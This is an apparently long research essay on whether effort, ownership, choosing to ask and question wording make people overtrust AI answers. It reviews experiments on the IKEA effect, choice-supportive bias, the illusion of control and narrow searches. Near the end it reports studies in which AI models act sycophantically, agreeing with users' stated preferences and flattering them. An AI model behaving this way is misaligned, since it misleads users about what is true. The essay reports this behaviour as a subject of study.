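The explanations make different predictions about answers. If people justify their effort, they should overrate an answer that took a long, tedious exchange to get. If competence matters, a tedious exchange that ends in failure should not make the answer seem any better, while a clever question that works the first time might make it seem much better. If the effect comes from a feeling of ownership, people might overrate an answer they did no work for, as long as it seems to be theirs.

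### From objects to beliefs

*The IKEA Effect & the Production of Epistemic Goods*, a philosophy paper, takes up the psychologist Tom Stafford's suggestion that people also overrate beliefs they have worked for. The paper distinguishes preferring a bookshelf because you built it, which is reasonable, from thinking it must therefore be a better bookshelf, which is a mistake. Similarly, you can reasonably prize a conclusion you reached on your own, but it is a mistake to think your labour makes it more likely to be true.

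The paper mainly argues that thinking for yourself is valuable enough to justify having some false beliefs. Suppose one person works things out but occasionally makes a mistake, and so believes that Idaho borders five other states when it borders six. Another person never makes mistakes, but their own thinking has played no part in any of their beliefs. The paper argues that you should prefer to be the first person. Even if that is right, counting the states yourself doesn't make the belief about Idaho true.

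Some kinds of work make a belief more likely to be true. If the traveller confirms the assistant's answer about the last train on the railway's website, they can reasonably be more confident in it. Typing a long question doesn't check the answer, although a clearer question may get a better one.

In *The SPOT Effect*, Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides (2017) tested whether people think a theory is more likely to be true just because it is theirs. SPOT stands for "spontaneous preference for own theories". As Jarrett (2017) describes in *Psychologists uncover a new self-serving bias*, participants imagined a distant planet with two species, the Niffites and the Luppites, and a theory that the Niffites preyed on the Luppites. Some participants read that the theory was their own, and others that it belonged to someone called Alex.

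Everyone then saw the same seven facts, one at a time, and after each one rated how likely the theory was to be true. The early facts mildly supported it (Niffites are bigger), while the last ones counted strongly against it (Luppites eat dead Niffites). People rated the theory higher if it was supposedly their own, and not only because they rated Alex's theory lower, since the same happened in an experiment that compared "your" theory with one that belonged to nobody.

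The effect was small. Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* (2016) quotes a range of d = 0.23 to 0.34 across the three experiments, where d is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average person with an "own" theory gave a higher rating than about 59 to 63 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

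Nobody in these experiments did any work to get the theory, so merely labelling a theory as someone's own can affect how true they judge it to be. But telling people to imagine that they have a theory also more or less tells them that they believe it, so some participants may have been playing the part of a believer. The experiments are also only loosely comparable to asking a question. A traveller who asks when the last train leaves has no theory to defend and forms a belief only after getting the answer.

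After that, people might start to treat the belief as a possession. In *Intellectual arrogance and intellectual humility*, the same three psychologists propose that people experience their important beliefs as valued possessions they must fight to keep. People might fight for a diagnosis or a business plan they had spent an evening working out with a chatbot, but few would fight for a train time.

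### Working for an AI's output

Several experiments have tested for an IKEA effect with generative AI. *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI* (Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 174 people in Germany created images with an AI system. People valued the images more when more human effort had gone into making them. Extra effort often also brings an image closer to what someone wants, which could not happen with the identical storage boxes.

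When people ask an AI model for text, their effort goes into writing the prompt. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), Joshi and Vogel had people write prompts of set lengths, from 3 to 150 words, for short stories that an AI model then wrote. The longer the prompt, the more people felt the story was theirs.

Their follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2026), allowed short prompts but made them harder to send. Anyone who wrote fewer than 150 words had to hold down the send button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The 29 participants wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership of the stories with either obstacle than with an ordinary button. But they always used the ordinary button first, so practice could explain part of the difference.

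In a second experiment, 30 people also got AI-generated suggestions for expanding their prompts. Their prompts grew even longer, but their sense of ownership did not increase. Perhaps longer prompts add less to people's sense of ownership when someone else thinks of the extra words.

A longer prompt takes more work, but it also puts more of the writer's own ideas into the story. People who feel that such a story is more theirs may therefore be right, and the effort itself could be irrelevant. Joshi and Vogel did not ask whether anyone thought the stories were better or believed anything in them.

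The largest of these experiments casts doubt on the idea that effort makes an answer seem better. In *Vibe Interventions* (2026), Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues asked 300 people to pick a goal of walking more, eating better or spending less time on screens. For 240 of them, an AI model built a small app to help. The researchers randomly varied whether the model received information about the person's interests, and whether the person could ask for up to three revisions.

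When the model had no information about people's interests, those who could ask for revisions typically took 28 minutes over the whole study, compared with 20 minutes for those who couldn't. The extra work made no detectable difference to any of eleven outcomes. For example, people's sense that the app was theirs averaged 2.80 on a five-point scale with revisions and 2.88 without. It averaged 3.49 when the model had information about their interests and they couldn't ask for revisions, but only 3.16 when they could. The comparison between having and not having this information was exploratory, but it suggests that people feel an app is theirs more because it suits them than because they worked on it.

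Among people who could ask for revisions, those who asked for more were less satisfied and felt less ownership. This is probably at least partly a selection effect, because people who dislike an app have more reason to change it. The result would also fit the finding about unfinished storage boxes. Participants said they had trouble describing the changes they wanted, and anyone who ran out of revisions before the app was right would have put work into something unfinished.

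The experiment can't rule out a small benefit of effort. Ahmed and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences of about half a standard deviation on their main outcomes, and the effect with the Niffites was smaller than that.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

People can also mistake an AI's answer for their own because they forget where it came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people for solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans. Participants first came up with ideas of one to three keywords, then wrote a sentence about each. A chatbot helped them with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether they had produced each idea and each sentence alone or with AI support.

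| How they produced the idea | How they wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92% | 85 |
| Alone | With AI | 64% | 80 |
| With AI | With AI | 79% | 79 |
| With AI | Alone | 38% | 80 |

When people had got an idea with the chatbot's help but written the sentence alone, they later said they had come up with the idea alone about 62 percent of the time. In those cases, they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Some answers counted as wrong may have been correct, since a person could have thought of an idea unaided while the chatbot was open.

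The last row of the table resembles an ordinary way of using an assistant, in which you ask a question and put the answer into your own words for an email or a report. A week later you may remember the point as your own idea. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that people could then trust a document more than they should, but didn't measure this.

If every idea people wrongly claim got the same boost as a theory labelled as theirs, and 62 percent of ideas were affected, belief in them would rise by an average of 0.14 to 0.21 standard deviations, which is slight. Even that estimate assumes that a false memory has the same effect as a label in an imaginary scenario. For people who trust AI more than themselves, forgetting the source might lower their belief instead.

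### From "worth more to me" to "more likely true"

The origami research comes closest to showing that people misjudge the quality of what they make, as well as being fond of it. Norton and colleagues asked another 14 students to fold a crane, bid for it and guess what the average student at their university would bid. The students bid $0.19 and guessed $0.21, whereas outsiders in the main experiment had bid $0.05. So the makers seem to have overestimated how much other people would value their work. But the sample was very small, and people may expect others to share their tastes even in things they haven't made. Overvaluing a paper crane is also very different from believing a wrong answer.

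Experiments on information give better evidence that effort might make an answer seem truer. The students who paid to see a ball, and the people who clicked to draw their own, changed their guesses about the world and not just how much they liked something. But they only paid money or clicked once, so the results make an effect of effort plausible without demonstrating one. Gregg and colleagues measured belief in the Niffite experiments, but participants made no effort. In the experiments on AI images, stories and apps, people did put in effort, but a story has no correct answer, and the researchers asked about value, satisfaction or ownership.

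A large effect on ownership would not necessarily produce a large effect on belief. For example, a parent can treasure a child's drawing of a horse without thinking it looks much like a horse.

The effort people spend also varies widely. Asking about a train takes a few seconds, far less than assembling a box, so any effect is likely to be tiny. It could be larger after an hour of drafting or programming with an assistant, although people would also have more chances to notice mistakes. And people often use AI to avoid effort, as many of those who requested event plans from Colombatto and colleagues' assistant may have done.

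No published experiment seems to have compared how the person who wrote a prompt and someone who didn't judge the same AI answer. A yoked design would suit the question, with each prompt writer paired with a partner who reads the same prompt and reply. Both would rate how likely the answer is to be correct and how much it feels like theirs. The researchers would randomly require some writers to produce longer prompts.

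If prompt writers feel more ownership of an answer than their partners do, but rate it as equally likely to be correct, then the IKEA effect makes people like an answer more without making them believe it more. Effort makes people too ready to believe answers if prompt writers give higher probabilities than their partners even to wrong answers, and the difference is larger after a longer prompt.

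## Does choosing to ask bias memory or create a feeling of control?

Asking a question always involves a choice, even when it takes almost no effort. The traveller who wants to know about the last train chooses to ask, chooses the assistant over the railway's website, and chooses what to ask about. A traveller who gets a pop-up has made none of these choices.

Two supposed effects of choosing could make people put too much trust in answers they asked for. Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to remember a chosen option as better than it was. The illusion of control is the feeling that choosing makes a good outcome more likely when it makes no difference.

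### Remembering the chosen option as better

In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) asked students to choose between two imaginary people, who in one version were possible roommates. Each had five good features and five bad ones. For example, the roommate from England was considerate when others were studying but often passed out drunk at parties, and the one from California was happy to lend out a car but left dirty laundry around the room. Later, the students saw all 20 features mixed with six new ones and said whether each had belonged to the first roommate, the second or neither.

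For each student, the researchers calculated how far these answers favoured one option, A, over the other, B:

score = (share of good features credited to A + share of bad features credited to B) − (share of bad features credited to A + share of good features credited to B)

They then expressed the scores in standard deviations from the group's average and reversed the sign for students who had chosen B, so a positive score means that memory favoured the option the student had chosen.

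| Decision | Students | Delay before the memory test | Bias towards the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates | 142 | 5 minutes | 0.22 |
| Blind dates | 75 | 45 minutes | 0.22 |
| Roommates, first group | 77 | 45 minutes | 0.35 |
| Roommates, second group | 172 | 5 minutes | 0.44 |
| Roommates, asked which one to reject | 207 | 5 minutes | 0.28 |

The bias was statistically reliable in all five groups and stronger for good features than for bad ones. In three groups, students also favoured their choice when they misattributed features that neither person had. They couldn't have considered those features when choosing, so at least part of the bias must have arisen when they tried to remember.

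These students made their own choices, so selection could explain the result. Someone who paid more attention to the English roommate's good points would be more likely both to choose that roommate and to remember those points. In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather addressed this by "reminding" some people that they had chosen an option they had rejected. People's memories then favoured the option they believed they had chosen.

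People seem to use their choice as a clue to details they can't remember. If you can't remember which potential roommate was good at resolving conflicts, you may guess that it was the one you picked, because you assume you had good reasons for your choice.

The same guesswork could affect a source's reputation. Suppose the traveller vaguely remembers a useful warning about a cancelled train. It came from the railway's website, but the traveller credits the assistant because they usually choose it. After enough of these mistakes, the assistant's record would look better than it is. But this can't explain why someone trusts an answer they have only just read, and these experiments didn't test people's memory of where information came from.

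### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Choosing may also change what people like. In 1956, Jack Brehm ran the first experiment using the free-choice paradigm, in which people rate or rank a set of items, choose between two of them, and then rate or rank the whole set again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall.

The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having thoughts that conflict with each other or with your behaviour. If you turn down an art print you liked, you can ease the discomfort by deciding you never liked it much.

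Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this pattern would appear even if choosing had no effect on anyone's tastes. In their simplest example, a child gives an apple, a banana and a cherry the same rating, chooses the apple over the banana, and then has to choose between the banana and the cherry. If the first choice did not change children's tastes, you might expect half of them to take the banana.

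But ratings are rough, and a child who picks the apple over the banana probably liked it slightly more all along. Only three complete orders of preference fit that choice:

- apple, banana, cherry
- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

The cherry ranks above the banana in two of the three orders. If the three orders are equally common, only a third of these children will take the banana, even though their tastes haven't changed.

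Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) had run an experiment like this in which four-year-olds chose between stickers. In the second choice, 37 percent of the children took the sticker they had rejected in the first. They concluded that rejecting a sticker had made the children like it less, but about as many children would have taken it if their tastes had not changed.

Chen and Risen then tested their argument with 15 art prints. Everyone ranked the prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Some chose before the second ranking and others after it. The table shows how many places the chosen print rose between the rankings plus how many the rejected print fell.

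| | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after the second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 people) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment (100 people) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

Choosing can't have caused the movement in the last column, because people hadn't yet chosen and didn't know they would have to. It happened because the second ranking and the later choice both reflected tastes that the first ranking had captured imperfectly. This accounts for about 80 percent of the apparent effect in the first experiment and about half in the second. The remaining difference was not statistically reliable in either experiment, though it came close in the second.

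Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof of their argument. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although part of it can be rescued. The experiments support the argument even without the proof.

### Experiments that avoid the problem

Later experiments used designs that avoid this flaw, and most of the evidence suggests that choosing changes tastes somewhat. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 of these experiments, with 2,191 participants in total. They found an average effect of d = 0.40 and no evidence that unpublished studies with null results explained it.

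One way to avoid the flaw is to control what people believe they chose. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan led people to believe they were choosing subliminally between options that were actually dummies. People later gave higher ratings to the option they thought they had chosen, but not when they thought a computer had chosen it. Their existing tastes couldn't have guided the choice, so selection can't explain the higher ratings.

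Johansson and colleagues (2013) used choice blindness, a method in which the experimenter misleads people about which option they picked. They too concluded that choices can affect later preferences.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no such effect in an experiment with real money. They offered people gambles such as a 32 percent chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Some participants were given a plainly worse alternative, such as one whose larger prize was 20 pence lower, while others were given a plainly better one, so the researchers could randomly determine who chose the original gamble and who rejected it.

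Everyone then chose between the original gamble and a new one that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse, such as a 38 percent chance of £3.70 and a 62 percent chance of £1.70. Over eight such pairs, people who had chosen the original gambles earlier picked them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for people who had rejected them. The analysis included 586 people, enough to detect a fairly small effect.

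The two sets of results may be compatible. The first choices in the gambling experiment were so easy that they would have caused little dissonance, as Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge. People may also be easier to sway about holidays and faces than about gambles whose prizes and odds they can see.

Someone who hesitates between two AI assistants may therefore like the one they pick slightly more afterwards. But none of these experiments tested whether people would also find its answers more believable.

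### Learning more from success than from failure

Choosing also seems to affect how people learn from results. *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), from the École normale supérieure in Paris, describes four experiments by Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues with about a hundred participants. People won or lost money on a series of choices, some made freely and some dictated by the experimenters. They gave more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones after free choices, but gave both equal weight after dictated choices.

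A simple model shows how this could inflate trust in an assistant. Suppose you keep a running estimate of how often the assistant is right. After each correct answer you move the estimate part of the way towards 100 percent, and after each wrong answer you move it part of the way towards zero. If you always move by the same fraction, your estimate will, on average, settle at the assistant's true accuracy.

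Now suppose the assistant is right 70 percent of the time, but you move 30 percent of the way after a correct answer and only 10 percent after a wrong one. Your estimate, V, stops drifting when the upward and downward moves balance:

0.7 × 0.3 × (1 − V) = 0.3 × 0.1 × V

This gives V = 0.875, so you would come to believe the assistant is right about 88 percent of the time. The fractions are invented, but any learner who gives more weight to successes than to failures will also overestimate how often the assistant is right.

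If people learn this way only about sources they chose to consult, they will overrate an assistant they question themselves but not one that sends them pop-ups. However, Chambon and colleagues tested choices that led directly to gains and losses rather than questions. Their participants also received feedback, whereas people often never find out that an answer was wrong.

Related research suggests that free choice changes how people treat results, but not always in ways that would inflate trust. In two of the experiments in *The influence of reward and loss outcomes after free- and forced-tasks*, rewards affected people's later choice of task more when they had chosen the previous task freely. However, *My choice, my actions* (2024) describes evidence that freedom to choose increases the brain's processing of both positive and negative feedback. If so, people who ask for answers might also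 pay more attention to an assistant's mistakes.

The bias can be useful. In computer simulations by Chambon and colleagues, artificial learners with this bias performed best on the same tasks. According to *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence*, the advantage is greater in stable environments than in changing ones. An AI assistant can change whenever its developer updates the model behind it, so a long run of successes may be weak evidence of how well the new version will perform.

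### Langer's lottery tickets

The best-known evidence for an illusion of control is a lottery experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1975. Some people chose their own ticket and others received one at random, but every ticket had the same chance of winning. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who chose their ticket wanted $8.67 to sell it back, compared with $1.96 for people who were given one. Those who had chosen were also twice as likely to refuse to sell.

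If people feel that choosing a lottery ticket improves its odds, they may also feel that choosing a question improves the odds of a correct answer. But the price people ask for a ticket doesn't show how likely they think it is to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* that the tickets in Langer's research carried football players, letters or symbols, so people may have picked one they liked. They may also have expected to feel worse if they sold a ticket they had chosen and it then won.

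Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people to test whether choosing makes people feel more likely to get what they want. The table shows some of the results.

| What the researchers measured | People who chose | People who did not choose |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of how likely they were to win, from 1 to 9 | 5.49 | 5.45 |
| Bet out of 50 cents on a number from 1 to 6 | 21 cents | 21 cents |
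| Bet when every number had a 35% chance | 18 cents | 18 cents |
| Bet when chances ranged from 10% to 60% | 25 cents | 20 cents |
| Estimated chance that their box, out of three, held the prize | 35.6% | 32.1% |

In the first nine experiments, choosing had no reliable effect on how confident people felt, how much they bet or how much they expected to enjoy a chocolate of unknown flavour. In the tenth, some numbers really did have better odds, and people who could choose bet more, as they should have. This showed that the bets were sensitive enough to detect an effect.

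### An existing belief that looks like an illusion

In four later experiments, people estimated the chance that their own box held a prize, and choosing the box did appear to raise their estimates. Most people still gave the correct odds. Klusowski and colleagues argue that the others already believed some boxes were luckier and picked the one they favoured.

Suppose one person in five thinks the middle box of three has a 50 percent chance and the other two have 25 percent each. Everyone else correctly says that each has a one-in-three chance. If people choose, the superstitious fifth take the middle box, and the average estimate is

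0.8 × 33.3 + 0.2 × 50 = 36.7 percent

If the researchers assign boxes at random, the superstitious people get the middle box only a third of the time, and the average is 33.3 percent. The gap of 3.4 points is about as large as the real one in the table, even though choosing changed nobody's mind. Chen and Risen found the same problem in research on liking.

To check this explanation, Klusowski and colleagues asked some people for their estimates before anyone had a box and others afterwards. They looked at each person's estimate for the box that person thought most likely to win. If choosing creates an illusion, that estimate should be highest after people choose.

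| Average estimate for the likeliest box | Before anyone had a box | After choosing | After random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 16 | 39.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% |
| Experiment 17 | 38.0% | 37.3% | 40.6% |

Monson and colleagues, at the universities of Bristol and Nottingham, then repeated the last experiment with 3,064 people. Of the people who had chosen a box, 22.0 percent gave the three boxes unequal chances, compared with 22.2 percent of those who had received one at random and 20.7 percent of those who had not yet got one. They calculated that the results for choosing and random assignment were 50 times more likely if choosing made no difference than if it did.

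Superstition was a much better predictor. People who agreed with statements such as "Your birthday affects your destiny" were more likely to give the boxes unequal chances.

These experiments didn't repeat Langer's ticket sale, so they don't explain the selling prices. They also involved a single quick bet, and neither team tested competition, familiarity or active involvement, which Langer thought could also create an illusion of control. A long conversation with an assistant is more involving than clicking on a box, so it could still create such an illusion. But the evidence gives little reason to expect one just because someone chose to ask.

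### Enjoying the choice

People can enjoy choosing without believing that it gets them better results. Shoval, Karsh and Eitam (2022), in *Choosing to choose or not*, had people open one of two boxes on a screen to win points. In one round of 50 turns they chose the box, and in another the computer told them which box to open. They won the same points in both rounds.

In the first experiment, 81 percent of the 107 participants wanted to choose for themselves in another round. On a nine-point scale, they rated their enjoyment at 6.5 when they chose and 5.0 when the computer did. Yet they thought they had won about the same number of points in both cases, on average 106 and 102 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who enjoyed choosing more were more likely to want to do it again, but how much they thought they had won made no detectable difference.

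People may rate an assistant more highly when it waits for them to ask partly because they enjoy being in charge, even if they don't think the answers are any better.

Some people also prefer not to choose. In one of the chocolate experiments by Klusowski and colleagues, 152 people could either pick from identical-looking chocolates or get one at random, and 69 percent preferred the random one. Choosing may be less appealing when people have nothing to base the choice on.

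### A little real control

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, tested the effect of real control rather than an illusion of it. Participants were much more likely to use a forecasting algorithm they knew was imperfect if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The size of the adjustment allowed mattered little, which suggests that they wanted some control but not necessarily a lot.

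This effect is larger and more practical than any in the lottery experiments. It could also improve accuracy, because in that research the people who could adjust the algorithm made better forecasts. They used the algorithm more, and the limits kept them from changing its forecasts much.

However, adjusting a forecast lets people decide the final number, while asking a question influences only what the system works on. In *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process and Their Impact on Algorithm Aversion*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022) confirmed that people use an algorithm more when they can change its output, but found that letting them influence its input had only a limited effect.

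Asking a question is closer to influencing an assistant's input than to changing its output. A conversation can offer both kinds of control, because people can ask a question and then edit the reply. If having this control leads people to use the assistant more, the freedom to edit may matter more than having asked. Pop-ups could offer that freedom too, for example by letting people change a suggested sentence before accepting it.

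People who can correct an algorithm's forecasts may also use it more because they expect to catch its mistakes, which is reasonable if they can spot them.

### What the asker chooses

In most of the experiments on liking and control, people choose an option and then judge that same option. Someone who asks a question chooses a source and a topic but not the answer. The traveller, for example, doesn't choose 23:10 as the time of the last train. Any effect of choosing therefore seems more likely to be on how people judge the assistant than on how they judge a particular answer.

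People can also overrate a source they chose even if choosing has no effect on them. Suppose two assistants are each right 80 percent of the time. Your impression of each is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low, and you ask whichever seems better. Three times out of four, at least one of your impressions is too high, so you ask an assistant that you think is right 90 percent of the time. Otherwise, both seem to be right 70 percent of the time. Your average impression of the assistant you ask is

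0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 70 = 85 percent

That is five points too high. Someone assigned an assistant at random would, on average, have an impression of 80 percent. Klusowski and colleagues cite Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova (2018), who found this kind of overoptimism. It arises because people tend to choose options they already overestimate.

In this example, people trust the assistant too much, but asking isn't the cause, because they would trust the same assistant just as much if it volunteered the answer. Showing them how often each assistant is right would help, but making them wait for a pop-up wouldn't.

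Sometimes people do choose the answer, as when someone asks an assistant for three explanations of a strange noise in their car and picks the most convincing one. The research on liking applies more directly here, because the rejected explanations could come to seem worse. But the person may also pick the explanation they already believed, which would make the effect of choosing look larger than it is.

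There is little evidence that choice-supportive bias or an illusion of control would make a single reply to a single question seem more likely to be right. Misplaced trust would most plausibly come from the uneven learning that Chambon and colleagues found, which would build up only over many questions.

Researchers could test whether choosing what to ask distorts learning by letting people choose a long series of questions for an assistant that is sometimes wrong, and telling them after each reply whether it was correct. Each asker would have a partner who sees the same questions, replies and feedback but doesn't choose the questions. Both would estimate how often the assistant is right, once before the series and once after. If choosing distorts learning, the askers' estimates should rise further above the true figure than their partners' do.

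## How does the wording of a question affect the answer and the belief in it?

People who ask a question choose its words as well as its topic. Someone worried about coffee might type "is coffee bad for the heart" or "how does coffee affect the heart." Choosing the topic can make an answer more informative, because a speaker with a stake in the matter can't hand-pick which fact to share. A leading question, such as the first one, can undo that advantage, because it tends to bring back pages and replies about harm whether or not coffee is harmful.

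Suppose you think coffee is as likely to be bad for the heart as not. You ask the leading question, which gets a "yes" with probability 0.95 if coffee is harmful and 0.85 if it isn't. After a "yes," the probability that coffee is harmful is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.53

You learn almost nothing from a "yes" to the leading question, because you would probably have got one anyway. A "no" would lower the probability that coffee is harmful to 0.25, but you would get one only a tenth of the time. Now suppose the open question gets an answer that stresses harm with probability 0.8 if coffee is harmful and 0.2 if it isn't. That answer should raise the probability of harm to 0.80. It is a mistake to believe a "yes" to the leading question as firmly as you would believe that answer to the open one.

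Asking could distort belief in two ways. The question can change which answer people get, and having asked can change how much they believe a given answer. A yoked design isolates the effect of having asked by giving the same answer to people who asked and people who didn't. Researchers can isolate the effect of the answer by having everyone ask and then varying the answer they get.

### Narrow search terms

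Leung and Urminsky (2025) report 21 studies with 9,906 people in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. They call a search term narrow if it leans towards one side of an issue, as "caffeine health risks" does. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs about six topics and wrote a search term for each. The share of narrow terms ranged from 9 percent for crime rates to 34 percent for the economic effects of the coronavirus, and these terms tended to lean towards what the person already believed.

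People mostly didn't seem to match their search terms to their beliefs on purpose. When 713 people wrote search terms about a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure of, only 8 percent said they were trying to confirm what they believed. The link between beliefs and search terms was almost as strong when those 8 percent were excluded (r = 0.31 instead of 0.34).

Leung and Urminsky tested whether search terms affect beliefs by randomly assigning people to search Google for one side of a topic or the other. On a seven-point scale, people who searched for the health benefits of caffeine rated its effects at 5.06 on average, compared with 3.51 for those who searched for its risks and 4.43 for those who searched for both. Beliefs also moved in the direction of the assigned term on the other five topics, by 0.29 (crime rates) to 1.39 (nuclear energy) standard deviations.

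The search terms also affected which drink people chose. In the Netherlands, 346 students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. The caffeinated version was chosen by 52 percent of those who had read about benefits and 36 percent of those who had read about risks.

These experiments compare opposite search terms, so they overstate the effect of wording when people choose their own terms, which usually aren't narrow. Another study, which better reflects everyday searches, measured 751 people's beliefs about caffeine before and after a search. Each extra point of initial belief predicted 0.64 extra points of final belief among people who used their own search terms, and 0.55 among those who had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks." Balanced wording slightly reduced the influence of people's earlier beliefs.

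People found it hard to correct the problem themselves. A second search didn't weaken the link between their initial and final beliefs, but imagining beforehand what the opposite search term would have turned up reduced the gap between people who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks from 1.67 points to 0.87.

Changing the results worked better. In one experiment, 793 people wrote their own questions about age and mental ability for a chatbot, which researchers had secretly instructed to give either the most relevant answer or a balanced one covering several perspectives. People who got the balanced answer had a more positive view of ageing afterwards (3.98, compared with 3.40) and found the answer just as useful and relevant. Since everyone had written their own question, the difference must have come from the answers. But the researchers measured how beliefs changed, not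 whether they became more accurate, and a balanced answer would mislead people on a subject where the evidence is one-sided.

### Searching to check false news

People who doubt a news story are commonly advised to look it up. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments with Americans, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. Six professional fact-checkers judged popular recent articles, and participants then rated the same articles with or without encouragement to search online. The table shows the effect of searching on the share of articles that people rated as true, in percentage points.

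| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups searched or did not | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people, before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3. As 2, but three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5. Separate groups, with a compulsory Google search | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in all five experiments. In the first and last, it raised belief in true articles at least as much, so people believed both kinds more but did not get worse at telling them apart. In the second and fourth, the increase for true articles could be due to chance. The second, third and fourth experiments had no group that rated the articles twice without searching, so some of the change may have come from thinking again.

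The last experiment also recorded what people typed and what Google showed them. About 9 percent of searches about false articles repeated the headline or web address. Of these, 77 percent returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21 percent of other searches. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine." Among searches containing "famine," 63 percent of those that also contained "engineered" returned an unreliable site, and none of the others did. Reliable outlets rarely use such a phrase, so searching for it mostly finds other sites that repeat the story.

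Aslett and colleagues measured the total effect of searching, which combines the effect of the results with any effect of having looked for them. Their data suggest that the results may matter more. People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched. If the act of searching made stories more believable, belief should have risen in this group too, unless the reliable sites reduced it by about the same amount. This evidence is weak because the researchers didn't assign people to good or bad results, and those who wrote better searches may have been better at spotting false stories anyway.

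### How phrasing changes an AI model's answer

An AI model can write a slanted answer to a slanted question from scratch, whereas a search engine has to find pages that match it. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) ran an early test of whether this makes one-sided searching worse. People asked more one-sided questions with conversational search built on a language model than with ordinary web search, and a model whose answers supported their opinion made the slant stronger. In one of Leung and Urminsky's experiments, people who merely read ChatGPT's reply to a narrow query moved towards the side the reply favoured, even though it acknowledged the other side.

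AI models also tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how far this depends on phrasing. They reworded 40 debatable questions, such as "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?", as statements, beliefs ("I believe that...") and convictions ("I am convinced that..."). Three AI models replied to the originals and the reworded versions, and two models graded the replies for signs of sycophancy such as flattery and excessive agreement.

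Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Sycophancy scores were about 24 percentage points higher for inputs that were not questions, and they rose as users expressed more certainty. Having the model rewrite a user's statement as a question before replying reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

The grading may exaggerate the advantage of questions. A reply can't easily agree too much with a user who hasn't expressed an opinion, so some of the gap follows from how the researchers defined sycophancy. The questions also had no clear answers, so the scores don't show whether the replies to questions were more accurate.

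Turning a statement into a question doesn't remove the asker's influence if the question still shows the asker's preference. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, gave 106 models 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow, and had them answer only "yes" or "no." Each model answered the same questions about both options, so a preference for one option couldn't affect the averages.

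| Question | Share of "yes": neutral | With "..., right?" | With "..., maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

(The last two columns turn the question into a statement with a tag, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?")

Even the neutral questions got very different answers. Someone who asks whether to go with Luna will hear "yes" more than twice as often as someone who asks whether Luna is better than Willow. Both answers may be right, since both names may be good enough without either being clearly better. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from "yes, go with Luna" that Luna is the better name.

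Many recent models agreed less often when the user sought agreement with "right?", whereas older ones tended to agree slightly more. But when users first said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often than usual after "right?" and 48 points more often after the stated preference. Parikh concludes that the models that resisted "right?" react to the form of the request, not to the user's desire for a particular answer.

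These two sets of experiments had no human participants. They isolate how wording changes the answer, and they can't show whether anyone believes it.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

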